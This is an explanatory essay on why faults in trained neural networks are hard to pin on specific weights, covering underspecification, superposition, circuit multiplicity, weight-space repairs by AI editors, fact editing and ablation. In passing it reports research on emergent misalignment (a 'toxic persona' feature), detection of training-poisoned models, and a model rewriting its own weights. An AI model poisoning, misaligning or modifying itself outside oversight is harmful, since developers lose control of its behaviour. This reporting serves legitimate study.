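|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| v1 from 1 to 2 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| w1 from 2 to 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| v2 from 1 to 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| b from 1 to 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

Changing v1 and changing w1 produce the same function, because the output depends only on their product and each change raises that product from 2 to 4. The changes to v2 and b produce two other functions. If the written requirements included f(0) = 2, an engineer looking for a single faulty weight would pick v2. If they included f(0) = 1 instead, the engineer would pick v1 or w1, but could not choose between those two from any requirement on f, however complete. Because the only written requirement is f(1) = 6, the engineer has no grounds for calling any of the four weights wrong.

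An engineer who blames the weight that needs the smaller change can reach different verdicts about networks that behave identically. Here, either v1 has to rise by 1 or w1 has to rise by 2, so the engineer would blame v1. But the same function can start from w1 = 1 and v1 = 2. Then either v1 has to rise by 2 or w1 has to rise by 1, so the engineer would blame w1.

Training doesn't resolve the question either. One step of gradient descent on this example, with a squared-error loss and a learning rate of 0.05, changes all four weights at once, raising v1 and v2 to 1.4, w1 to 2.2 and b to 1.2. The output becomes 6.16 at x = 1 and 1.68 at x = 0, and none of the four repairs produces that second value at x = 0.

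Each labelled photograph supplies one equation for the weights to satisfy, so more examples would rule out more repairs. But a network with a million weights and 100,000 photographs has far more unknowns than equations, so even a perfect fit would normally leave many possible settings. Separately trained networks can end up with different settings, a condition known as underspecification.

Conventional code has the same ambiguity, although engineers seldom notice it. An engineer could repair the buzzer code by correcting the mistyped 1.5 to 2.5, or by leaving the 1.5 alone and having the module that calculates the time to impact multiply its result by 0.6. Since 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5, both repairs make the buzzer sound at the same, correct moments, so nobody could tell from the buzzer alone which module had been at fault.

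The low-level requirements place the fault in the digit. LLR-32 sets the limit at 2.5 seconds, which the digit violated, while the time calculation followed the formula in LLR-31, which has no factor of 0.6. To blame v1 in the small network, an engineer would need a similar requirement for its hidden neurons, such as a rule that the first one must output twice its input, but nobody writes such rules for a trained network.

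### One neuron, several features

An investigator who looks at neurons instead of single weights will often still find it hard to assign blame, because many neurons respond to several unrelated features rather than just one. A feature is a recognisable property of the input, such as a wheel or a brake light. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats or proper names, depending on the context.

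A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. It kept four when each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90 per cent of the time.

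In the pentagon, the two numbers represent a position on a sheet of paper, and each feature has its own direction, 72 degrees from the next. A feature's reading is how far the position lies along its direction. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are 0.31, and the remaining two are −0.81. ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, which leaves only a weak false reading for each neighbour.

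The arrangement fails when certain features are present together. Suppose two features are present, one on either side of a third that is absent. Each present feature gets a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent one gets 0.62. This seldom matters if each feature is rare, because two of them hardly ever appear together. When they do, an investigator will find no weight out of place. The network makes the mistake because its weights were arranged to keep the average error low, and this input is unusual. An engineer could not easily correct one feature alone, because all five share the same two numbers.

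Larger layers have much more room for this. A space of n dimensions can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n.

The toy networks prove that superposition can happen, but it is less certain how common it is in working networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over. A survey, *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), cites experiments in which the early layers of language models tended to hold many features in superposition, while middle layers included neurons dedicated to single high-level features. It also cites researchers who think that some neurons acquire several roles by accident, for example through noise in training. The interpretability company Goodfire has argued that many individual neurons in language models are already interpretable.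 Superposition is therefore a good reason not to assume that a neuron has only one role, though a particular neuron may.

A rare hazard is likely to share weights with other features. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that rare features suit superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions that overlap less with others. A stationary white van at dusk is both rare and safety-critical. Unless the developers choose a loss function that heavily penalises mistakes about such vans, training will handle them like any other rare feature.

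### Several explanations that fit

Some researchers look for units larger than neurons, called circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections that can reproduce a particular behaviour without the rest of the network. If every behaviour had exactly one circuit, an investigator could at least attribute a failure to that circuit.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subset of its neurons and connections as a separate network. Eighty-five of these subsets computed the function perfectly.

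Méloux and colleagues next asked what each circuit was doing. Exclusive or can be computed by several procedures. For example, "either input, but not both" gives the same answers as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tried to label each neuron as a logical step, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its measured outputs. They found an average of 535.8 consistent labellings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network. They also started with two procedures and looked for places in the network that, when altered, behaved like the procedures' steps. Both procedures fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

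These totals count the same procedure in different neurons as separate explanations, so they exaggerate how much the explanations disagree about what the network computes. But the location matters to someone who has to identify the faulty part.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, which suggests that learning more tasks leaves fewer alternative circuits. Large models learn many tasks, so this might reduce the ambiguity in them. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that their networks are toys but argue that anyone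 who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger ones should show why.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested small language models on questions that took two steps to answer, such as one that led from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their outputs with the values they had taken when the model answered only the first step. In most cases the model then preferred the first-step answer, such as "Simba", to the final answer, such as "Scar". Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing the whole group's outputs changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This count is provisional because Yavuz compared the models' scores for the two answers without checking the text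 they would have written.

Circuits can also look more different than they are. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Every circuit was for copying an item from earlier in a sequence, but some were extracted using common words or word fragments and others using rare ones. The circuits had different connections, yet those extracted for rare items also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. An investigator who compared several extractions could attribute a failure to that core with more confidence than to any single circuit.

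Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much less agreement when he varied the analysis instead of the inputs. He searched for circuits for one task in one older language model, GPT-2 small, using thousands of combinations of settings, all taken from published software. He summarised each circuit by its size and by whether the early, middle or late layers were mainly responsible. Two summaries chosen at random disagreed 73 per cent of the time. Much of that disagreement reflects circuit size, which an analyst partly chooses. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only by layer, the disagreement fell to 27 per cent. This is the fairer figure, but two competent analysts could still easily place the same behaviour at opposite ends of the model. The circuits also did different things when he tested them, so they were not just variants of one mechanism.

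### What survives reordering and rescaling

Reordering and rescaling destroy less information than they may seem to. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that every ReLU network design with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings where the function determines every weight, apart from order and scale. The number of independent ways to vary the function is the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, or 998,000 for a network with a million weights and 2,000 hidden neurons. In other regions, settings that differ by more than order and scale compute the same function even though no neuron is superfluous, so the result doesn't cover every trained network.

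The theorem doesn't apply to the small network above, which has only one input, but the network follows the same pattern. Someone who knew f(x) for every x could work out b, v2 and the product of v1 and w1. Engineers could fix v1 and w1 by convention, for example by requiring them to be equal, which would make both about 1.41. Each weight would then have a definite value, but the convention would not explain what the neuron was for.

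In a sense, directions also keep their role when the numbers that describe them change. Researchers often treat the outputs of a layer as a point in activation space, which has one dimension per neuron, and look for directions that correspond to features. Elhage and colleagues describe this for word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a language model. If an engineer multiplies every list by an invertible matrix and undoes this in the weights that follow, the model's behaviour doesn't change, but every number in the lists may. A direction still leads from "man" to "woman", and the later weights still respond to it, though its coordinates are different.

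But activation space is also ambiguous, because it can contain directions that the network never uses. Suppose an engineer adds a third neuron to the small network, with output ReLU(100 · x) and an outgoing weight of zero. The network still computes the same function, but for positive inputs the new neuron has by far the largest output in the layer. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved that two networks with one hidden layer can compute exactly the same function while having almost unrelated patterns of activation, and that the possible differences grow as neurons are added. An investigator who finds a "stationary van" direction must therefore also check that later layers use it.

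Theiss and colleagues also identified what these symmetries leave unchanged. However an engineer applies them to the small network, at least one neuron must switch at x = −1 and another at x = 0, because the slope of f changes at those points. If the network also has the smallest weights that can produce its function, under certain conditions its pattern of activation is unique, and each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. Developers often penalise large weights during training, which pushes a network towards the smallest weights but does not guarantee that it reaches them.

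Every symmetry preserves the function a network computes, but investigators can't infer the mechanism from that function. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), thirty small networks all performed a counting task with perfect accuracy, but the smallest set of neurons that carried the key variable had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

An investigator can still experiment on the particular network that was in the car. It had one set of weights, so changing one of them has a definite effect. Researchers have found single weights whose removal ruins a language model, and have repaired some faults by editing a few weights. In the small network, setting v1, w1 or v2 to zero reduces f(1) from 4 to 2, while setting b to zero reduces it only to 3. These results show how strongly the output depends on each weight, but an engineer would still need a requirement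 for a weight or its neuron before calling that weight faulty.

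## Experiments that locate and repair faults inside a network

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, about a failure that did seem to come from a specific part of a model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to another AI model's weights and asked it to repair a fault without any training. They call this weight-space programming.

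The faulty model was Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba with about 800 million weights, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. On MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 7.9 per cent. In 93 per cent of its answers, it repeated the same stretch of reasoning until it reached a limit of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Astra could analyse the weights in Python and run Qwen on practice problems, with a budget of 50 requests. A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from its neurons, each of which has a column of outgoing weights. Astra found a direction in the running list that stayed active during loops, and found that neurons in layers 15 and 19 were adding to it. It then subtracted that direction from 64 columns in each of the two layers. Each column has 1,024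 weights, so the edit covered 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the model.

The MATH-500 score rose to 48.1 per cent, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33.1 per cent. Qwen's score on an instruction-following test also rose, from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent, even though Astra had used only mathematics problems. Some improvement outside mathematics was to be expected, because a model that never finishes its reasoning can't do well on any test.

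Salloum and Ali (2026), in *Tree-Ising*, calculated from the published logs that Astra needed 158 turns, 89.7 million tokens and 15.6 hours for the repair, at a cost of about $312. Two earlier attempts, one with 10 requests and one with 25, had failed.

### Other repairs for the same loop

Other researchers mostly did not trace the loop to layers 15 and 19, though they should have if it was a defect in those layers.

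Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave the same faulty model to a different editor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. With 50 requests, Claude raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.7 to 58.1 per cent, a larger gain than Astra's. But all of Claude's edits acted at the model's output, and none altered the direction that Astra had removed.

Part of Claude's repair was to shrink, by a single factor, the scores the language model gives to possible next tokens, which makes its choices more varied. The probability of choosing a token is proportional to exp(score / T), where T is a setting called the temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0 and T is 1, the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second. Halving every score reduces that ratio to about 2.7, exactly as doubling T would. Claude also adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's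 reasoning. When Kundu tested the change of scale by itself, the model scored between 20.9 and 22.1 per cent. He estimates that this change accounts for about a third of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain in following instructions.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) used Astra again in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, running three separate searches for edits that would improve the same model's mathematics. They didn't allow changes to the final scaling or the output weights. The searches weren't exact repeats, since one began with narrower instructions about loops. All three settled on layer 23, the last layer, but their edits had little else in common. The smallest edit changed only the outgoing weights of neuron 507. Astra built a direction from the difference between words of doubt, such as "However" and "Maybe", and words of progress, such as "Therefore" and "Next",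 and subtracted it from those weights. The model should now be less likely to reconsider whenever that neuron is active.

Salloum and Ali also edited layers 15 and 19 but chose the changes by mathematical optimisation. They allowed only simple operations on each weight, such as doubling it or flipping its sign, and searched for a combination that weakened the loop while disturbing normal reasoning as little as possible. Under the same test conditions, their version scored 54.6 per cent, compared with 51.7 per cent for Astra's original edit.

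| Repair | What it changed | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | 131,072 weights in layers 15 and 19 | 40.2 |
| Salloum and Ali | 112,630 weights in layers 15 and 19 | 46.7 |
| Kundu | Scale of all output scores, plus the scores for "Wait" and the end of reasoning | 51.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, main search | 1,023 weights in layer 23 | 29.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, first rerun | 1,037,572 weights in layer 23 | 5.0 |
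| Hu and colleagues, second rerun | 1,981,083 weights in layer 23 | 27.3 |

Readers can't use the table to rank the methods, because the teams used different rules and slightly different test conditions. But it does show that the 131,072 weights in the MIT result were not the faulty part in the same sense as the mistyped digit in the buzzer program.

Salloum and Ali provide some independent support for layers 15 and 19. They measured how strongly the neurons in each layer pushed towards looping, and layers 15, 19 and 23 stood out. They excluded layer 23 because the last layer writes directly to the output, which left the same two layers as Astra's. But they decided to exclude it after seeing the scores, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Using the same rule, they then selected layers 15 and 19 in a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B, and editing those layers raised its score on a set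 of school mathematics problems from 21.6 to 69.4 per cent. In both models, every fourth layer can look back precisely over the earlier text, and layers 15, 19 and 23 are all of this type. A model presumably needs such a layer to copy its own earlier output. However, when Salloum and Ali ranked the layers by a standard gradient-based method, layers 14, 21, 18 and 16 came out highest.

### Why a repair does not identify the cause

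Showing that part of a network caused a failure takes more evidence than showing that editing that part fixes it. An engineer can stop a false alarm by cutting the wire to the buzzer, but that doesn't mean the wire was faulty. To identify the cause, the engineer has to establish what produced the failure before anyone changed anything.

An edit might have stopped Qwen's loop by removing its cause, by blocking it at a later stage, or by making the model's text more varied, so that it escaped loops whatever their cause. Claude's change of scale worked in the third way. An operator could get the same effect by raising the sampling temperature, without changing any weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), a working note from the Alan Turing Institute, cites a critic who found that the gain from the MIT edit shrinks sharply under other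 sampling settings. An investigator could therefore reasonably attribute some of the failure to the settings in the surrounding software.

The evidence suggests that Qwen failed because it kept rechecking its work and didn't stop, but nobody can say which weights caused this. Several successful repairs made the model less likely to reconsider or more likely to conclude. Salloum and Ali tested these two effects separately on 128 practice problems. When their edit only weakened the rechecking loop, 53 per cent of answers still hit the length limit, compared with 23 per cent when it also pushed the model towards concluding.

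Other repairs show even more clearly that correcting a failure does not require finding its cause. In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, Coelho and Solowjow (2026) edited networks that control robots. Their edits add a corrective movement when the network's internal activity matches a known failure state. The original fault remains, as it does when a driver steers slightly right because the car pulls to the left. To check that the correction itself caused the effect, they compared it with random edits and with the same edit reversed.

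Takehi and colleagues had Astra repair a simulated car that drove into a ramp and stalled. Astra changed 3.5 per cent of the weights, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. Kundu had Claude repair two other control networks. One never got its car up a hill, and the other left a lunar lander hovering. Success rose from zero to 100 per cent for the car and to 85.6 per cent for the lander. Kundu examined the edited networks and found that they carried out textbook control methods. Claude had in effect written a new controller over the old one, so an investigator learns nothing from the repair about what was wrong with the old one.

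*Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) describes the repair of a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that a collider produces. The network's classification could change because of one particle with very little momentum. Claude agents repaired this fault, but none of their edits acted mainly on the component that the researchers' separate analysis had identified as the main reader of the signal behind it. Telling the agents the physical explanation for the fault made the repair faster but no better.

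The cleanest way to test a diagnosis is to plant a fault, because the experimenter then knows the right answer. *Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* (2026) describes faults planted in the weights of a model that handles both images and text, so that the researchers could compare every edited weight with its original value. Computers store weights with limited precision, however, and rescaling a row of weights and rounding it again leaves a detectable pattern. A repairer might therefore find the altered weights without understanding the fault. The researchers removed and restored such patterns to test whether the repairs depended on them. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space* (2026) reports effective repairs on another set of planted faults, though the benefits varied with which part of the model the researchers had damaged and how. Success on planted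 faults may not carry over to faults that arise in training, because those have no original values to restore.

### Facts that researchers could edit but not place

The gap between finding and fixing was familiar before weight-space programming. It first became clear in work on individual facts.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find where a language model holds a fact. It uses three kinds of run:

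1. The researchers give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its internal activity at every layer and token. The model predicts "Seattle".
2. They run the prompt again but add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The model no longer predicts "Seattle".
3. They repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one piece of the recorded activity, and note which pieces bring "Seattle" back.

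In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, activity in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a particularly large effect. Meng and colleagues concluded that the neurons there help to recall facts, and devised a way to rewrite those facts. If W is the table of outgoing weights and x is the neurons' activity, they replace W with W + u·vᵀ, which changes the layer's output from Wx to Wx + (v·x)u. They choose v so that v·x is large when the text concerns, say, the Eiffel Tower and close to zero otherwise, and u so that the model then outputs "Rome" as the tower's location. The edit worked well, which seemed to confirm that the tracing had found the right place.

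In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing where a model stores a fact shows where to edit it. For many facts, they traced where the model seemed to hold the fact and then tried editing it at various layers. They found almost no relation between the tracing results and the success of the edits, which often worked in layers where tracing gave no sign of the fact. They also tried several variants of the editing task. In one, the tracing results helped somewhat to predict success, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

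Causal tracing identifies activity that is enough to recover an answer after someone has disrupted the model. Editing requires a place where a change can override the answer, and there may be many such places, including ones that played little part in producing it. Hase and colleagues showed that a successful edit can't confirm that tracing has found where a fact is, though they didn't show that tracing is wrong.

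Edits to facts also have side effects. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) created MQuAKE, a test of whether an edited model draws the consequences of its new fact. A model edited to give a country a new leader should also change its answer about the leader's spouse, but edited models often failed to. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli edited the same model repeatedly. It slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities, and then broke down abruptly. A later paper from the same group, *Rebuilding ROME*, traced some of the most abrupt breakdowns to irregularities in the ordinary code that made the edits, and a corrected version avoided them.

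### Failures with no defect to find

Takehi and colleagues also tried their method on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that seldom loops. Its MATH-500 score was about as low as Qwen's, but Astra could not raise it significantly. The score rose from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent, according to *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Russian site iXBT, in *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), summarised the explanation that the model's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one local problem that an edit could remove. Kundu had no more success with Claude, getting a change of −0.8 points, which is within the range of chance.

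A search limited to 50 requests could have missed a local source. But two different editors failed on Gemma after succeeding on Qwen, and the obvious explanation is that Gemma never learned enough mathematics. Training would have had to build that skill, probably across many layers, so there may be no faulty part to repair. Tracing can reveal a missing function in conventional software, but a missing skill leaves no such gap in a network, because every weight has some value. The test scores alone, 7.9 per cent for Qwen and 6.8 for Gemma, would not show that Qwen had a removable obstacle while Gemma apparently lacked the ability.

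Hu and colleagues' wider results fit this explanation. They ran 16 searches on seven kinds of test, using Qwen3.5-0.8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-9B. On the small model, Astra's edit for mathematics raised the score on a science test by 20.1 points, more than the 17.1 points from an edit made for the science test itself. This would be expected if the same failure to finish was lowering both scores. On the larger model the gains were small or absent, at most 3.0 points. Astra kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches. One edit to the larger model raised its score on practice mathematics problems by 29.7 points but lowered its score on the real test by 0.35 points.

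These results can't show whether the method fails on large models because of their size. Qwen3.5-9B already scored 97.7 per cent on MATH-500, so it had no comparable defect to remove. A 27-billion-weight model that edited itself did somewhat better, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But in the eight sessions the newspaper describes, the model withdrew five of its edits, and three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves.

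Nobody has yet repaired a model the size of Astra in this way. The repaired models in the MIT work are thousands of times smaller, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. In the same article, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, cautions that Astra probably learned to do this from earlier experiments by people. If so, Astra may do best on the kinds of fault that people have already described.

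### Following the mechanism behind one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used diagrams called attribution graphs to try to work out how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers.

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers first trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made up of many more features, few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They discarded the weak links, grouped similar features by hand and labelled the groups, which gave them a diagram of how the model produced its answer. To test the diagram, they raised or lowered the activity of some features in the original model and checked whether the answer changed as predicted.

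In one case, the researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. The graphs suggested that the model answered because it recognised Karpathy's name, although it didn't know his papers well enough to name one. In this model, features that lead it to decline a question are active by default, and "known entity" features suppress them when it recognises a name. In a related experiment, the researchers asked about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and the model said it didn't know him. When they artificially activated the "known entity" features, it claimed that he played chess.

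The feature was arguably right to activate, because the name was familiar, though people often describe this as a misfire. The fault was that recognising a name was enough to switch off the model's caution about everything connected with that name. Nobody had set a requirement that the feature or the link could have broken, such as "decline unless you know the particular fact asked for". An investigator can still use the graph to predict that the model will make similar mistakes about other people whose names it has learned better than their work, which would be impossible from a replay of the arithmetic.

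Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. The substitute features also reproduce the model imperfectly, so each graph leaves some of the model's computation unexplained. An investigator can't choose which failure to investigate, and a given failure would probably be among the three quarters that the method doesn't explain well.

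In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated why models that OpenAI, where they worked, had trained further on a narrow set of bad answers began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared the model's features before and after this training and looked for those whose activity had risen most. The feature most closely tied to the malicious answers, which they called a toxic persona, responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters.

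Raising the feature's activity in the original model produced malicious answers, and lowering it in the misbehaving model reduced them. Together, these results are stronger evidence than a repair alone, because cutting the buzzer's wire stops a false alarm even if the fault is elsewhere, but cutting the wire of a healthy buzzer doesn't start one. They don't show that the feature was the only route to the behaviour. The feature is also a direction in the activity of many neurons, so even a complete success would not identify particular weights. The feature was active because of the extra training, so someone who wanted to prevent a recurrence would have to examine that training.

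### Networks that people can read

All these methods are attempts to recover a structure that training did not reward the network for making clear. Another option is to build networks with a clearer structure.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), also at OpenAI, trained small language models on Python code and forced almost all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do a given task, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for that task, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention step carries that information to the end of the text. The model could still do the task after they deleted the rest of the network, but not after they deleted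 the circuit. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality.

An engineer could describe the function of each of those neurons almost as a low-level requirement. But such models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues have not shown that a large model trained this way would remain readable.

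Goworek and colleagues found an even clearer case in networks that nobody had trained. They asked Astra to write the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, using only the game's rules and source code. In one such network, Astra made only 815 of the 20,486 weights nonzero. Two neurons track the ball's direction, four compute where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Two AI models that were not allowed to run the network each independently translated its weights into a Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

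So weights alone don't make a network opaque. If someone decides what each neuron is for and then chooses the weights, others can trace the design. But Astra could do this for Breakout only because a few written rules can describe a strategy for the game. When Goworek and colleagues asked for a network that recognises handwritten digits, again without training, Astra's versions were right about 50 per cent of the time. A trained network of the same size reached 97 per cent, and a crude method that compares each picture with the average picture of each digit reached 82 per cent. This supports the older argument that people train networks for tasks they can't break down into requirements.

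Goworek and colleagues also tested whether Astra could detect sabotage by reading weights. In all 10 attempts, it picked out a small language model poisoned during training, and in seven out of 10 it picked out one poisoned by extra training afterwards. It never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour, so its findings would be enough to reject a component but not to explain an accident.

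Nick Cammarata, who made Goodfire's case that many neurons in trained networks are already interpretable, attributes much of the apparent muddle in early models to ordinary, mostly fixable problems. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of what he calls neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work solid and important but objects to how some people received it, saying in particular that the earlier figure of 1.7 per cent is not comparable with the new one. If the estimate holds up, an investigator will be able to describe many of the neurons that took part in a failure, but those descriptions would not settle which neurons should have behaved differently.

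### Behaviours with backups, and weights without them

Researchers often test whether a part is responsible for something by removing it and seeing what changes, a method called ablation. This works well for a car's buzzer, because removing it stops the buzzing, but it can be badly misleading in a network, where other parts may take over the removed part's function.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". The researchers found a few attention heads (separate units of the attention mechanism) that copy the right name to the end. Removing these heads barely reduced the model's performance, because other heads that had been doing little began to copy the name instead. The researchers called these replacements backup heads.

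McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw similar behaviour in a 7-billion-weight model and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. When they removed one attention layer, a later layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even though the developers had not switched off random neurons during training, a technique that teaches a network to cope with missing parts. Rushing and Nanda (2024) confirmed the effect in several families of models in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They also found that the compensation is usually incomplete, varies a great deal from one prompt to another, and sometimes exceeds the loss. Some of it comes simply from the final scaling step, which enlarges whatever signals remain.

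If an error persists after an ablation, the result is hard to interpret. Suppose an investigator removes a group of neurons from the camera network and it still puts the stationary van at 60 metres. The neurons may have had nothing to do with the mistake, or they may have caused it in the car and a backup may have reproduced it in the laboratory once they were removed. Researchers can partly get round this by measuring what each part contributed in the original run before they remove anything, or by removing several parts together, though the number of combinations grows quickly. A repair that removes one source of a dangerous behaviour might also leave another that can produce it.

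By contrast, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found single weights with no effective backup. When they set one such "super weight" in the 7-billion-weight model Llama-7B to zero, the model produced gibberish and its scores on multiple-choice tests fell to the level of guessing. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights did far less harm. The super weight sits in an early layer and produces one enormous value that persists through the later layers. Without it, the model gives far too much probability to common words such as "the".

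This is the most exact localisation in the literature, a single weight at a known position, but it is of little help in assigning blame because the model needs that weight for nearly everything it does, right or wrong. If Llama-7B had given someone dangerous medical advice, removing the super weight would stop the advice, but it would also stop the model from giving any coherent answer.

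## Experiments that vary random seeds and training data

An investigator who can't find a faulty part inside a network can look for the cause in its training run instead. People chose the settings and data for that run and can change them one at a time. After the mistake about the white van, engineers can retrain the camera network with a different random seed, or without some of the photographs, and see whether it still makes the mistake.

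### One recipe, many networks

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed between runs. The 50 networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photographs, averaging 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

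They then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose 24-fold to 2.4 points. A network's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on damaged pictures. Two of these networks typically disagreed on the labels for 16 per cent of even the ordinary photographs, and for about half of the photographs of objects in unusual settings.

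In the medical experiment, D'Amour and colleagues made ten networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random numbers used at the start of fine-tuning (further training of an existing network for a particular task). Their scores varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test, and chance would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). For two of the networks, the researchers also compared the predicted risks with the actual frequency of disease. The results were nearly identical for both networks on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different on the new one. Only 287 pictures came from the new camera type, so the experiment is better evidence that the networks differed than of how much they differed.

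D'Amour and colleagues call this condition underspecification, meaning that many different trained networks satisfy the same training and test criteria. All ten retinal networks had the same architecture, training data and loss function, and all scored well on the standard test. They still disagreed on pictures from a new camera, so these criteria did not determine how a network would handle such pictures. The networks' behaviour depended partly on random numbers, and nobody had a reason to prefer one set of numbers over another.

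It makes more sense to blame the criteria than the seed, because nobody had required the network to work with the new camera or tested whether it did. Another seed might have prevented a particular failure, but nobody could have known that in advance, and that seed might have caused a different failure. Conventional requirements also leave gaps, but engineers record how they fill them, as they did with the 99 seconds in LLR-31. For the retinal networks, the corresponding choice came from a random number generator and is not recorded in any document.

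Retraining with new seeds can also help diagnose a failure. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. They cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any network trained well on those pictures would tend to learn the same shortcut. If engineers retrain the camera network ten times and all ten versions misjudge the white van, the cause is probably something they share, such as the photographs or the loss function. If only three do, the criteria allowed both good and bad behaviour. Such repeated retraining is affordable for a small network but not for a language model that cost millions of dollars to train.

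### Seeds in language models

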